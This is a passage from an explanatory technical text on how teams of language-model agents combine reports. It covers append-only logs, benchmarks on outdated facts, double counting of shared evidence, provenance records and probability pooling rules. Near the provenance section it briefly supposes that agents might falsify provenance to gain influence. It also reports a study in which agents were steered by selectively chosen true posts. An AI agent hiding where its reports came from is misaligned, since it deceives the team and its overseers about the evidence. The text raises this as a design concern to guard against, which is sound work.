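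The original proof covered only certain database queries. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the result to functions on any ordered inputs and outputs, and to tasks with several acceptable answers. It also identifies what coordination must do when a task isn't monotonic, which is to rule out further inputs that could change the answer. In an election with three voters, officials can announce a winner as soon as two votes agree. If the first two votes differ, they can't announce "no majority" as the final result until the polls close. Similarly, a team that wants to act on "the latest reading of the door" has to set a cut-off for new readings.

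Agents don't need to coordinate when they update a log by only adding entries. The entry "B's sensor showed closed at 12:00" remains a true record of what the sensor showed, even if the door opens at 12:05. Agents can combine such logs in any order and remove duplicates. Agents with the same log can then calculate the same current belief from it.

Retracting a report can leave agents with different records even though they received the same messages. Suppose B discovers that its sensor was stuck and asks the others to delete its report. An agent that receives the report before the request deletes the report. An agent that receives the request first finds nothing to delete, then stores the report when it arrives. Overwriting a value causes the same problem.

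Agents can mark the report as withdrawn by adding a record called a *tombstone*, instead of deleting it. They keep all reports and tombstones, but count a report only if it has no tombstone. The agents then end up with the same records whatever order the records arrive in. However, an agent will still count a withdrawn report until the tombstone arrives.

Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a similar arrangement in Amazon's shopping carts. Servers can add and remove items without coordinating, but the server that handles the checkout may not have received every change. One solution is to list all the earlier changes in the checkout message, so the server can wait for any it hasn't received. An agent that orders an irreversible action can list the reports and withdrawals it relied on. The other agents can then check that they have the same evidence, but they can't rule out that someone has a newer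 reading.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5*, applies the theorem to a travel-planning experiment with several language-model agents. The agents added what they learned to a shared notebook and never edited earlier entries. With the notebook and an agent to direct the discussion, they produced acceptable plans 25% of the time, compared with 7.5% for a single agent. Meiklejohn argues that the notebook worked without locks or similar controls because the agents only added to it. The theorem explains why the agents' copies would match, but the experiment didn't compare this notebook with an editable one.

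Matching records can still be wrong or out of date. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they are recent, and if B's sensor is stuck and nobody notices, agents with identical logs will agree on a wrong answer.

### How well language models notice outdated facts

The following experiments each tested a single model or memory, not a team. They are still relevant to teams because an agent has to handle old and new reports in its context, whoever sent them.

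Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. When one statement had the current answer and the other three were unrelated, two Qwen models answered all 74 questions correctly. After the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. In all 50 errors, the model chose the outdated version.

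Age may not be the only cause, because the outdated answers often matched common knowledge and the new ones contradicted it, as when a later statement named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. Both models are also small. Still, software can avoid the problem by showing the model only the current version of each statement and keeping old versions in the log, or by clearly marking old versions as replaced.

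That approach works only if the software knows that a statement is outdated. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested changes that nobody states outright. In one of their examples, a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan around it. The researchers built 400 such cases, hid them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three kinds of question about each:

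- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a question that assumes the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a request for a commuting plan.

| System | Direct question | Question assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
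| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of any model without added memory software. It did better when both messages concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, than when one fact affected another, as with the leg and the bicycle. All the models date from March 2026 or earlier, so later ones may do better. Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one case, the assistant is expected to infer that a user who found a desert scorpion in a boot has moved away from Portland, but the user could be travelling.

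The low scores on questions that assume the old fact matter for teams of agents, because agents often build assumptions into their requests. An agent told "since the door is closed, send the forklift round the back" may comply even if it has seen a newer reading that the door is open. It is safer to ask "is the door still closed?" first.

Systems often failed even when they found the new information. Chao and colleagues tested LightMem, a memory system running on GPT-4o-mini, with questions that assumed the old fact. It retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but 99.0% of those answers were still wrong. LightMem had rarely marked the old fact as outdated when the new one arrived.

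CUPMem, the researchers' own system, makes that decision when it stores a new fact. It looks for older facts that the new one could affect, including facts on other subjects, and keeps, replaces or retires each one, or marks the current state as unknown. With CUPMem, GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the model still did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary requests. The researchers also designed the test, so the gain may be smaller on other tests.

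STALE is about update, because the user's life has changed. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, mainly tested revision. In one of their two tasks, a model had to find the fault in an electrical circuit from a series of instrument readings. In the other, it had to find a hidden rule about groups of three numbers. After each piece of evidence, the model listed every explanation that was still possible, and software checked the list. The researchers looked for three failures:

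- *failed stay*: the model changes a correct list after evidence that adds nothing new
- *failed update*: the model doesn't correct its list after learning that an earlier piece of evidence was wrong (this is revision in Katsuno and Mendelzon's sense, despite the name)
- *failed isolation*: irrelevant text, such as an appeal to authority, makes a correct list wrong.

On the number task, Qwen3.5-9B failed in these ways in 47.0%, 60.0% and 83.7% of cases. A case counted as a failure if the model made an error in any of three attempts. Corrections were harder to use when they came longer after the mistaken evidence. Larger models had the problem too. In a separate trial with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%.

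Instructions to track the evidence carefully didn't reliably help, and they raised Qwen3.5-9B's failed updates on the number task from 60.0% to 69.0%. Training that rewarded correct lists reduced these failures to 8.0%, and training on the circuit task alone reduced them to 34.0%. When there are few possible explanations and the evidence is precise, a designer can also have software keep the list, as the researchers did to check the answers.

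### Choosing between newer and more reliable reports

Singh compared three rules for choosing the current value from a series of conflicting reports. Last-write-wins takes the newest report, and frequency counting takes the most common value. *Reliability-weighted updating* uses Bayes' rule, as in the door calculation, and gives more weight to reports from more reliable sources. Singh first compared the rules in a simulation without a language model.

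The weighted rule scored 67.1 when it treated every source as equally reliable, slightly worse than last-write-wins at 73.5. Given each source's true reliability, it scored 100, compared with 74.3 for last-write-wins and 48.2 for frequency counting. The extra calculation was therefore worthwhile only with good information about the sources. Real systems have to estimate reliability, so they will seldom do as well as a simulation that supplies it.

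In a second test, a language model estimated reliability from the wording of each statement, giving "confirmed" more weight than "I think". The weighted rule again scored 100 on ordinary cases, compared with 67 for last-write-wins, 46 for frequency counting and 90 for a language model that read all the statements. But Singh had written those cases so that confident statements were usually true. When the true statements sounded hesitant and the false ones confident, the weighted rule scored 0, last-write-wins 42 and frequency counting 50. Reliability weights should therefore be based on a checked record of the agent's past statements rather than on how confident it sounds.

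Last-write-wins is often good enough when sources rarely contradict one another. Singh found that replacing the weighted rule with last-write-wins didn't reduce accuracy on questions about ordinary long conversations.

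## Finding reports that rest on the same evidence

In the door example, C only repeats B's note that the door is closed. If B's reading is fresh, it favours closed by 9 to 1, and C's report should leave those odds unchanged. A team that treats C as a second sensor makes the mistake of *double counting* and multiplies 9 by 9 to get 81 to 1. After adding A's camera, which favours open by 4 to 1, the team will put the chance that the door is open at 5% instead of 31%.

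Teams of agents can easily count the same evidence twice without noticing. A lead agent may send one document to several workers, or two workers may find the same web page through different searches. Information can also return to the agent that first sent it. If C's report is based on B's sensor reading and B takes the report as confirmation, B becomes more confident because of its own reading. To avoid this, a team has to trace each report to its *evidence root*, the original observation or document it is based on. The root of C's report is B's sensor reading.

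### When another report adds nothing

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a precise definition of a report that adds nothing. Suppose a team has already accepted a set of reports R and receives another report, Z. Z adds no information about the state Θ if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. Bara calls such a report an *epistemic Sybil*, after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many. C's report fits the definition even though C honestly passed on what B wrote.

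Whether a report adds anything depends on what evidence the team already has. If B's message never arrived, C's would be as useful as B's, so a team that ignored all second-hand reports would lose evidence. Rewording B's note adds no information about the door, even if C writes a page of argument around it. But a model that paraphrases a report may correct a mistake in it using knowledge from its training, and that correction can be new evidence.

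However many agents process an observation, their reports together can't contain more information about the state than the observation did. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which the next section covers, the majority in a large enough group of competent, independent voters is almost certain to be right. But jurors in a courtroom all judge the same evidence. Dietrich and List (2004) proved in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, the chance of a correct majority verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If a thousand agents read B's fresh note without error, their majority is right 90% of the time, so adding readers can't help a team that needs 95% confidence before it acts.

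### Why agreement doesn't reveal its source

Agreement between independent witnesses is persuasive because they are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Suppose an agent reading a worn label sees it clearly half the time and otherwise guesses. If the label has one of 1,000 equally likely stock codes, a single report is right about 50% of the time. Two independent reports of the same code are right 99.9% of the time, because two guesses would rarely match. If the question is only whether the label is red or blue, a single report is right 75% of the time and two matching reports are right 90%.

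The stock code was the less probable claim beforehand, but it becomes the more credible one when two witnesses report it. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in a book by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, discusses this effect as "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. The effect depends on the witnesses being independent and at least partly reliable. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann expect reports that fit together to raise confidence under these same conditions. Agreement among reports with a likelihood ratio of 1, like those from a stuck sensor, adds nothing. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston, 2021) summarises proofs by Huemer, Olsson, and Bovens and Hartmann that under certain conditions agreement cannot raise a claim's probability.

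If the two agents instead relayed a single reading of the label, their matching codes are right only half the time. Bara proved that no rule can handle both situations correctly from the content of the reports alone. Suppose the prior is even and two reports, each right with probability p, both give the door as closed. The probability that it is closed is

- p, if one report is a copy of the other
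- p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), if the two reports are independent.

With p = 0.9, these are 90% and 98.8%, as in the earlier example of agents who saw either the same coin flip or different ones. The listener receives the same two messages either way, so any fixed rule based only on the messages must give the same answer in both cases. The best compromise is halfway between the two, which is off by 4.4 percentage points in either case. Knowing how accurate each source is doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes that the listener knows p.

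Similar wording may be a useful clue to copying, but independent reports can also be worded alike, and copied ones can be worded differently. In one of Bara's tests, four estimates came from either one document or four. Software then replaced the explanation attached to each estimate with standard text, written in either similar or different styles. A program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations found 1.4 more groups on average when the styles differed, but only 0.04 more when the estimates came from four documents instead of one. The test was deliberately artificial, so it doesn't show how often ordinary wording misleads.

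Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales tested similar methods on real news in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026). They searched 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 for overlapping text and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The search caught 92% of reprints that the researchers had lightly edited, but none of the 200 articles that three language models had each reworded.

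Comparing names, dates and numbers worked much better on reworded articles, catching 91% of one model's rewrites and wrongly flagging only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. However, it recognised only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had used the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. Such methods are most useful for material from outside the team, which often arrives without a record of its origin.

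### How much several readings of one source are worth

Reports that rest on the same evidence can differ. Two agents who separately read a blurred invoice may make different mistakes, and comparing their readings can remove some of these, but not a mistake in the invoice itself.

In Bara's model, each numerical report contains an error from the source, which all the reports share, and a separate error from reading it. Let ρ be the share of the total error variance that the reports have in common, which is also the correlation between their errors. Then m reports are worth

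m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones. For ten reports with ρ = 0.7, this is 10/(1 + 0.7 × 9) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Worth of 2 reports | Worth of 10 reports | Worth of 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.7, no number of reports is equivalent to more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, independent reports. The formula is exact when the errors are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated. For yes-or-no reports it is approximate, and a team can apply it to the log-odds. If ten agents report "open", each with a likelihood ratio of 4, and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the combined ratio is about 4^1.37, or 7 to 1, whereas treating the reports as independent would give more than a million to 1.

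Bara measured the effect of ignoring this correlation. A small language model read short, somewhat inaccurate memos about the revenue of invented companies and calculated each total from three figures. Software combined the model's estimates into 95% intervals, which should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The share that do is the *coverage*. With one reading per memo, coverage was 0.940. With 32 readings of the same memo, all treated as independent, it fell to 0.263 because the intervals were far too narrow. The number of reports was not itself the problem, since coverage was 0.927 with 16 readings from 16 different memos, which were correctly treated as independent.

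Allowing for the shared memo kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940. This was still too low for large numbers of readings, mainly because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. After Bara allowed for that too, coverage stayed between 0.940 and 0.953. The correlation between two readings of one memo, calculated from the measured variances, was about 0.81, so 32 readings were worth about 1.2 independent reports. The memo's inaccuracy accounted for less than half of the shared error. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, so other teams would need to measure their own correlations.

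Counting every root once avoids this overconfidence but can waste evidence, because it is exactly right only when a root's reports always err together. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact weights for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.702 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.274 at 0.6, and 1 if the reports are always right or wrong together. Bara's formula gives slightly higher values for the two middle cases, 1.875 and 1.364.

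### Combining estimates when the correlation is unknown

A team often doesn't know how far two estimates depend on each other. For numerical estimates, it can use *covariance intersection*, a cautious method that Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. Suppose two agents estimate a forklift's position as a and b. Their covariance matrices, A and B, describe how uncertain each estimate is in each direction. The combined estimate c and its covariance C are

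C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹

c = C[ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b]

The weight ω is between 0 and 1, and designers usually choose it to make C as small as possible. Because the two weights add up to 1, combining an estimate with a copy of itself leaves it unchanged. If neither agent understates the uncertainty of its estimate, the uncertainty of the combined estimate won't be understated either, however the agents' errors are correlated.

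This protection reduces precision. Suppose the first agent's error has a variance of 1 square metre from east to west and 9 from north to south, and the second agent's has the reverse. With ω = 0.5, the combined variance is 1.8 in each direction. If the team knew the errors were independent, it could add the two inverse matrices in full and get a variance of 0.9. For a single number, such as a temperature, covariance intersection keeps the more precise of the two estimates.

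Bara recommends a method of this kind only when the dependence between reports is unknown. A team that knows its reports are independent should count them in full, and one that knows how they depend on each other should use that knowledge. Even knowing part of what two estimates share can let the team combine them less cautiously.

### When different models make the same mistakes

Two models that examine separate evidence may still make related errors, because they learned from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs from a set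 of 349 models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with an expected 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this similarity, because when the key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so if the pattern has continued, current models share more of their mistakes than those did.

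Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-choice questions correctly, and both get 12 of the same questions wrong. Both are then right on 72. If their wrong answers matched at random, they would agree on about 4 of the 12, and an answer they agreed on would be right 95% of the time. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as in the study, that falls to 91%. The second model's agreement is still useful, but less so than a team would calculate if it assumed that wrong answers match at random.

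The same problem affects a model that checks other models' work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it approved wrong answers that matched its own. The problem gets worse when agents read the same selection of evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) had several agents read the same misleading selection of true posts and vote on unsupported rumours. More than half of the rumours won a majority.

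A team that wants an independent second opinion should therefore look for a different kind of observation. Asking another model to look at the same camera image can catch a misreading, but it won't reveal that the camera is pointing at the wrong door. Sending a robot to the door might reveal that mistake.

### Telling a language model which reports share a source

Metales and colleagues tested whether models allow for shared sources when told about them. They used false claims about invented people, which no model could check from memory. The table shows how often four models accepted the claims. For the last column, the researchers added a note that all three reports were reprints of one news-agency story.

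| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated reprints as confirmation, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected when given the note, accepting fewer claims than it did from a single report and rejecting every true claim about invented people. It apparently took the note as a warning that the story was false. All four models are now old, and newer ones may handle the note better.

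Removing the copies before the model saw them worked better than describing them. In a test with claims inserted into real articles, the researchers showed the model only the earliest report from each group of detected copies. Phi4 then accepted 14% of the false claims that language models had reworded and spread, down from 67%, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama's acceptance of the false claims fell from 62% to 9%, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had also been persuading it of those. The method did nothing against two sources that had agreed on a lie without copying each other.

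Simply requiring two separate sources was less reliable. If a detector catches 92% of copies and a false story has ten copies, the chance that at least one passes as a new source is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%.

A more capable model can recognise a shared source and still double count it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, because one clinical trial often produces several. In one case, GPT-5.5 had the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. The researchers asked it which was independent of that report, a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE, and it chose correctly all ten times. But when they gave it the later STRIVE paper in separate conversations and asked it to combine the evidence, it counted that paper as independent confirmation all five times.

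GPT-5.5 behaved the same way in two other cases. In two later cases, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine evidence by trial. The model then went from making the error four times in five to never making it, and it still gave credit to the independent trial. Five cases can't show how common the error is, but they show that recognising a shared source isn't enough to prevent it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) drew a similar conclusion from 500 scenarios. Two models with 27 billion parameters became much more responsive to source reliability when given a structured record of the evidence and an explicit principle for weighting it.

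Shao and colleagues found that instructing models to count each source once can also make their estimates less accurate. The models estimated the probability of a yes-or-no state from six reports, three from each of two sources. The prompt included how accurate the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other. The instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source. The researchers scored each answer by its squared distance from the correct probability.

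Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability. With it, they discarded four of the six reports. When the errors were independent, all six reports were useful, so the models' average score worsened from almost zero to 0.044. GPT-6 Luna, which had stayed too close to the prior, improved by 0.014 even though it rarely followed the instruction exactly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight throughout. The instruction worsened its score by 0.030 when errors were independent and improved it by the same amount when the reports from one source always agreed.

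A milder note told the models that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something. It was safer, never making any of these four models worse by more than 0.0002, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict instruction did when reports always agreed. Designers can choose between such prompts by running both on past cases with known outcomes and comparing the squared errors. Krishna and colleagues' grouping instruction carries less risk of discarding evidence, since it kept every paper and only asked the model not to count one trial as two.

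### Keeping provenance records

*Provenance* is the record of where a report came from, when, and through whose hands. To prevent double counting, each report should carry:

- an identifier for its evidence root, such as a particular tool call, file version or web page
- the time of the original observation
- the agents and messages through which it passed
- the model that read, summarised or reworded it
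- any other reports on the same question that its author had already seen.

The last item matters because an agent that has read "closed" in B's note may interpret an unclear camera image as "closed" too. Its report then depends partly on B's sensor, although the agent lists the camera as the report's root.

With these records, software can group the reports by root before any model sees them and remove those that only repeat another. It can apply the discount to separate readings of one root, using a correlation measured on past cases. It should keep any detail found only in a repeated report, such as results for a new group of patients in a later paper on the same trial.

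A provenance record can show that C's report came from B's note, but it can't show that two reports with different recorded sources are independent, because they may share a cause that wasn't recorded. Two door sensors may share a faulty power supply, and two websites may have taken a figure from the same press release. Reports may also draw on what a model learned in training, which doesn't appear in a record of tool calls. The original observation can also be wrong even if the record of it is authentic.

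Agents may have a reason to falsify provenance. If independent reports get more weight, an agent can gain influence by hiding that it copied its report. The system that runs the tools, rather than the agents, should therefore write the provenance records. Bara notes that some sources must stay confidential, as when a journalist wants to prove that two informants are different people without naming them. Cryptographic proofs might allow this, but designing a system in which nobody gains by lying about provenance remains an open problem.

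The same records let a designer check for double counting afterward. Zhang and colleagues used agent and tool-call identifiers to trace facts from what each source returned, to what the workers sent, to what reached the lead agent and its final report. They were looking for lost contradictions, but the method also works for finding evidence that was counted more than once. If three supporting reports in the final answer trace back to one tool call, the team had only one observation. Confidence that rises without new evidence is also a warning sign. In the door log, the odds that the door was closed would jump when C's message arrived, although no agent had read a sensor since B.

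A designer can also test the step that combines reports before relying on it. If the designer sends the same report twice under different agents' names, with its provenance attached, the result should be the same as when it is sent once. Two agreeing reports based on independent evidence should raise confidence. A system that ignores the second report in both tests is discarding evidence. For the loading door, a system that passes both tests sets C's report aside and keeps A's camera evidence, at 4 to 1 for open, and B's ten-minute-old reading, at about 1.8 to 1 for closed.

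## Combining reports into one belief

After a team has dated its reports and set aside the copies, it has to combine the rest into a single probability. A *pooling rule* is a fixed formula for doing so. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the theory of such rules, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) argues that the right rule depends on whether the agents share their evidence. No pooling rule can recover facts that the probabilities leave out, such as whether two connectors match.

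### The three main rules

Suppose n agents report probabilities p₁ to pₙ that a claim is true. The *weighted average* is

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The *weighted geometric mean* raises each agent's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × … × (oddsₙ)^wₙ

These weights also add up to 1, so the rule averages the agents' log-odds. The *multiplicative rule* multiplies the odds in full and then removes the prior that the agents share. In log-odds, with L₀ for the shared prior and L₁ to Lₙ for the reports, it is

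L = L₁ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)L₀

*A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments* (Bordley, 1982) derives its formula from general principles. In 2010, Franz Dietrich developed the version with a shared prior.

Suppose two agents start from an even prior and put the chance that a door is closed at 90% and 80%. The equally weighted average is 85%. Their odds are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1, so the geometric mean of the odds is the square root of 36, or 6 to 1. That is a probability of 86%. The multiplicative rule gives 36 to 1, or 97%. It is the only one of the three that can give a higher probability than either agent did.

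### What each rule preserves

Averaging lets a team pool each claim separately. The result for a claim depends only on the agents' probabilities for that claim, so adding another claim to the list can't change it. Averaging also leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged. When there are more than two possible states, weighted averages are the only rules with both properties, according to proofs that Dietrich and List summarise.

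The drawback of these properties is that an agent must have the same weight on every subject. Suppose a network specialist puts the chance that the network caused an outage at 80%, and a database specialist puts the chance that the database caused it at 80%. If the team fully trusts each specialist on its own subject, the two probabilities add up to 160%.

An average can also depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose two agents read the same blurred label and put the chance that a box is fragile at 20% and 80%. Both then receive the same trustworthy message, which favours "fragile" by 4 to 1. If they update on the message before pooling, they move to 50% and 94%, which average 72%. If they pool first, they get 50%, and the message raises this to 80%. Someone who controls when the message arrives can therefore influence the result. The geometric mean gives 80%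 in either order, a property called *external Bayesianity*.

The multiplicative rule gives the same result whether one agent updates on private evidence before pooling or the group updates on it afterwards. Dietrich and List proved that only multiplicative rules have this property. But if both agents include the same message in their reports, the rule counts it twice and gives 94%.

### When to multiply and when to average

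*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends multiplying with an example from David Christensen. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose for a patient, and an equally qualified colleague, who worked it out independently, is 96% sure. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, even though the colleague agrees. Multiplying raises it to 99.9%, which is reasonable because two independent calculations would rarely both be wrong.

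Multiplying the agents' odds is exact if the agents are calibrated, started from an even prior and have independent evidence, because each agent's reported odds then equal the likelihood ratio of its evidence. An agent that has seen nothing reports 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, so it doesn't change the product. But adding that agent to the two that reported 90% and 80% would lower the average from 85% to 73%.

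If the agents have the same evidence and differ only in how they judge it, multiplying is wrong. If two runs of a model read the same file and both report 90%, the second report adds no evidence, so the pooled answer should stay at 90%. Averaging and the geometric mean both give that answer. Dietrich and List prefer the geometric mean in this case because it handles new shared evidence consistently. The two rules differ most near certainty. For reports of 50% and 99.9%, the average is 75% and the geometric mean is 97%.

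Dietrich and List conclude that averaging may be fair to the agents but doesn't use their evidence properly. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) point out that averaging amounts to picking one agent at random, in proportion to the weights, and adopting its belief. Averaging does use the evidence properly in at least one situation, when exactly one of two sensors is connected to the door and nothing in their readings shows which. If one indicates a 90% chance that the door is closed and the other 80%, the right answer is 85%.

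Averaging can also do well when agents are overconfident. If two independent agents each say 90% but are right only 70% of the time, multiplying their odds gives 98.8%, while their true accuracy supports only 84%. The average, 90%, is closer. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of forecasting research, found that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Averaging is a reasonable fallback when there are no records to calibrate the agents or measure how far their errors overlap.

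Most teams fall between independent and fully shared evidence. They can use one formula for the whole range:

L = L₀ + d × [(L₁ − L₀) + … + (Lₙ − L₀)]

The discount d sets how much of each agent's evidence to count. Setting d = 1 gives the multiplicative rule, and d = 1/n gives the geometric mean with equal weights. If the agents' errors have correlation ρ, the previous section's formula for the worth of several reports gives d = 1/[1 + ρ(n − 1)]. Easwaran and colleagues suggest the same kind of adjustment, giving each of five agents a weight of 3/5 if their opinions together are worth those of three independent agents. A plain multiplicative rule has no discount, and *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* calls this an essential shortcoming of an early version of the rule.

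### Removing the shared prior

In another example from Easwaran and colleagues, friends in Southern California are planning to go to the beach on Saturday. Before seeing any forecast, each puts the chance of sun at 80% because it is sunny there 80% of the time. If two of them multiplied their odds, they would get 16 to 1, or 94%, although neither has learned anything about Saturday's weather. Dividing by their shared prior odds of 4 to 1 brings the result back to 80%. If each friend then saw independent evidence that raised their own estimate to 90%, multiplying their new odds and dividing by the prior odds would give 95%.

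When an event has a low prior probability, two agents can each think it unlikely even though their combined evidence makes it likely. Suppose 10% of a supplier's shipments arrive late. Two agents start from that rate and, after seeing independent evidence, each put the chance that today's shipment will be late at 40%. Both think it will probably be on time, and averaging their estimates would still give 40%. But each agent's evidence has moved the odds of a late arrival from 1:9 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 6. Multiplying the prior odds by both ratios gives 4:1, or an 80% chance that the shipment will be late.

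The same correction works for any evidence that all the agents have seen, such as the shared inspection in Chu and Shen's sensor test. The team calculates the shared prior after the inspection, so the rule counts the inspection only once. If the agents had different priors, the team can add up how far each agent's log-odds moved from its own prior, then add the total to the log-odds of a group prior. Dietrich and List suggest using the geometric mean of the individual priors as the group prior, since the individual priors rest on the same background information.

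The rule also requires the reports that agents made before they talked to one another. Suppose three agents with independent evidence start from an even prior and report 80%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying their odds gives 90%. If the two at 60% first exchange views, each moves to 69%, and multiplying the odds from the three current reports gives 95%, because each of those two agents' evidence now counts twice.

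### Questions with more than two options

When a question has several options, the team can pool by multiplying the n agents' probabilities for each option, dividing by that option's shared prior n − 1 times, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Each agent needs to report a probability for every option. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two agents start with three equally likely options, and both end up giving the second a probability of 1/3.

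| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second agent | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Pooled | 30% | 40% | 30% |

Option 2 becomes the most likely because each agent has evidence against a different one of the other options. If both agents had reported the first agent's probabilities, option 2 would have fallen to 29%. A lead agent that asked only about option 2 would get 1/3 from both agents in either case, so it couldn't tell the cases apart.

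Sending a whole distribution also helps the two agents described earlier, who both put a coin's chance of heads at 2/3, one after a single toss and the other after four. If each sends a probability for every possible bias of the coin, multiplying the two distributions gives a 5/7 chance of heads, the same as if one agent had seen all five tosses. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains why multiplying opinions about such chances in effect adds one agent's evidence to the other's.

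### When an agent reports zero

Under the geometric mean and the multiplicative rule, a single report of 0% makes the combined probability 0%. If two agents report 90% and a third reports 0%, both rules give 0%, while the average is 60%. If one agent reports 0% and another 100%, both rules divide zero by zero. Dietrich and List avoid this by allowing only probabilities above zero.

Software can replace 0% with a small minimum, but the result depends on the minimum chosen. With an even prior, a minimum of 0.1% gives a multiplicative result of 7.5% in this example, and 2% gives 62%. The team should base the minimum on how often the agent is wrong when it reports 0%. A later section covers rules that limit the effect of false reports more generally.

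### Finishing the door calculation

The table shows the result of combining the reports about the loading door under each rule, with equal weights and an even prior, as the team corrects its evidence.

| Reports combined | Average | Geometric mean | Multiplicative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C as sent | 67% closed | 73% closed | 95% closed |
| A and B, without C's copy | 55% closed | 60% closed | 69% closed |
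| A and B, with B's reading aged ten minutes | 58% open | 60% open | 69% open |

The multiplicative rule is correct for the last row because the camera and the sensor are separate devices with unrelated errors. A's reading favours open by 4 to 1, and B's old reading favours closed by about 1.8 to 1. The combined odds are about 2.3 to 1 that the door is open, or 69%.

Correcting the evidence mattered more than the choice of rule, because all three rules favoured "closed" with the raw reports and "open" with the corrected ones. The multiplicative rule was the most misleading with the raw reports because it counted C's copy in full as new evidence.

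With the slower rate of change considered earlier, 0.5% a minute, the same calculation would give 61% closed.

### Combining yes-or-no reports

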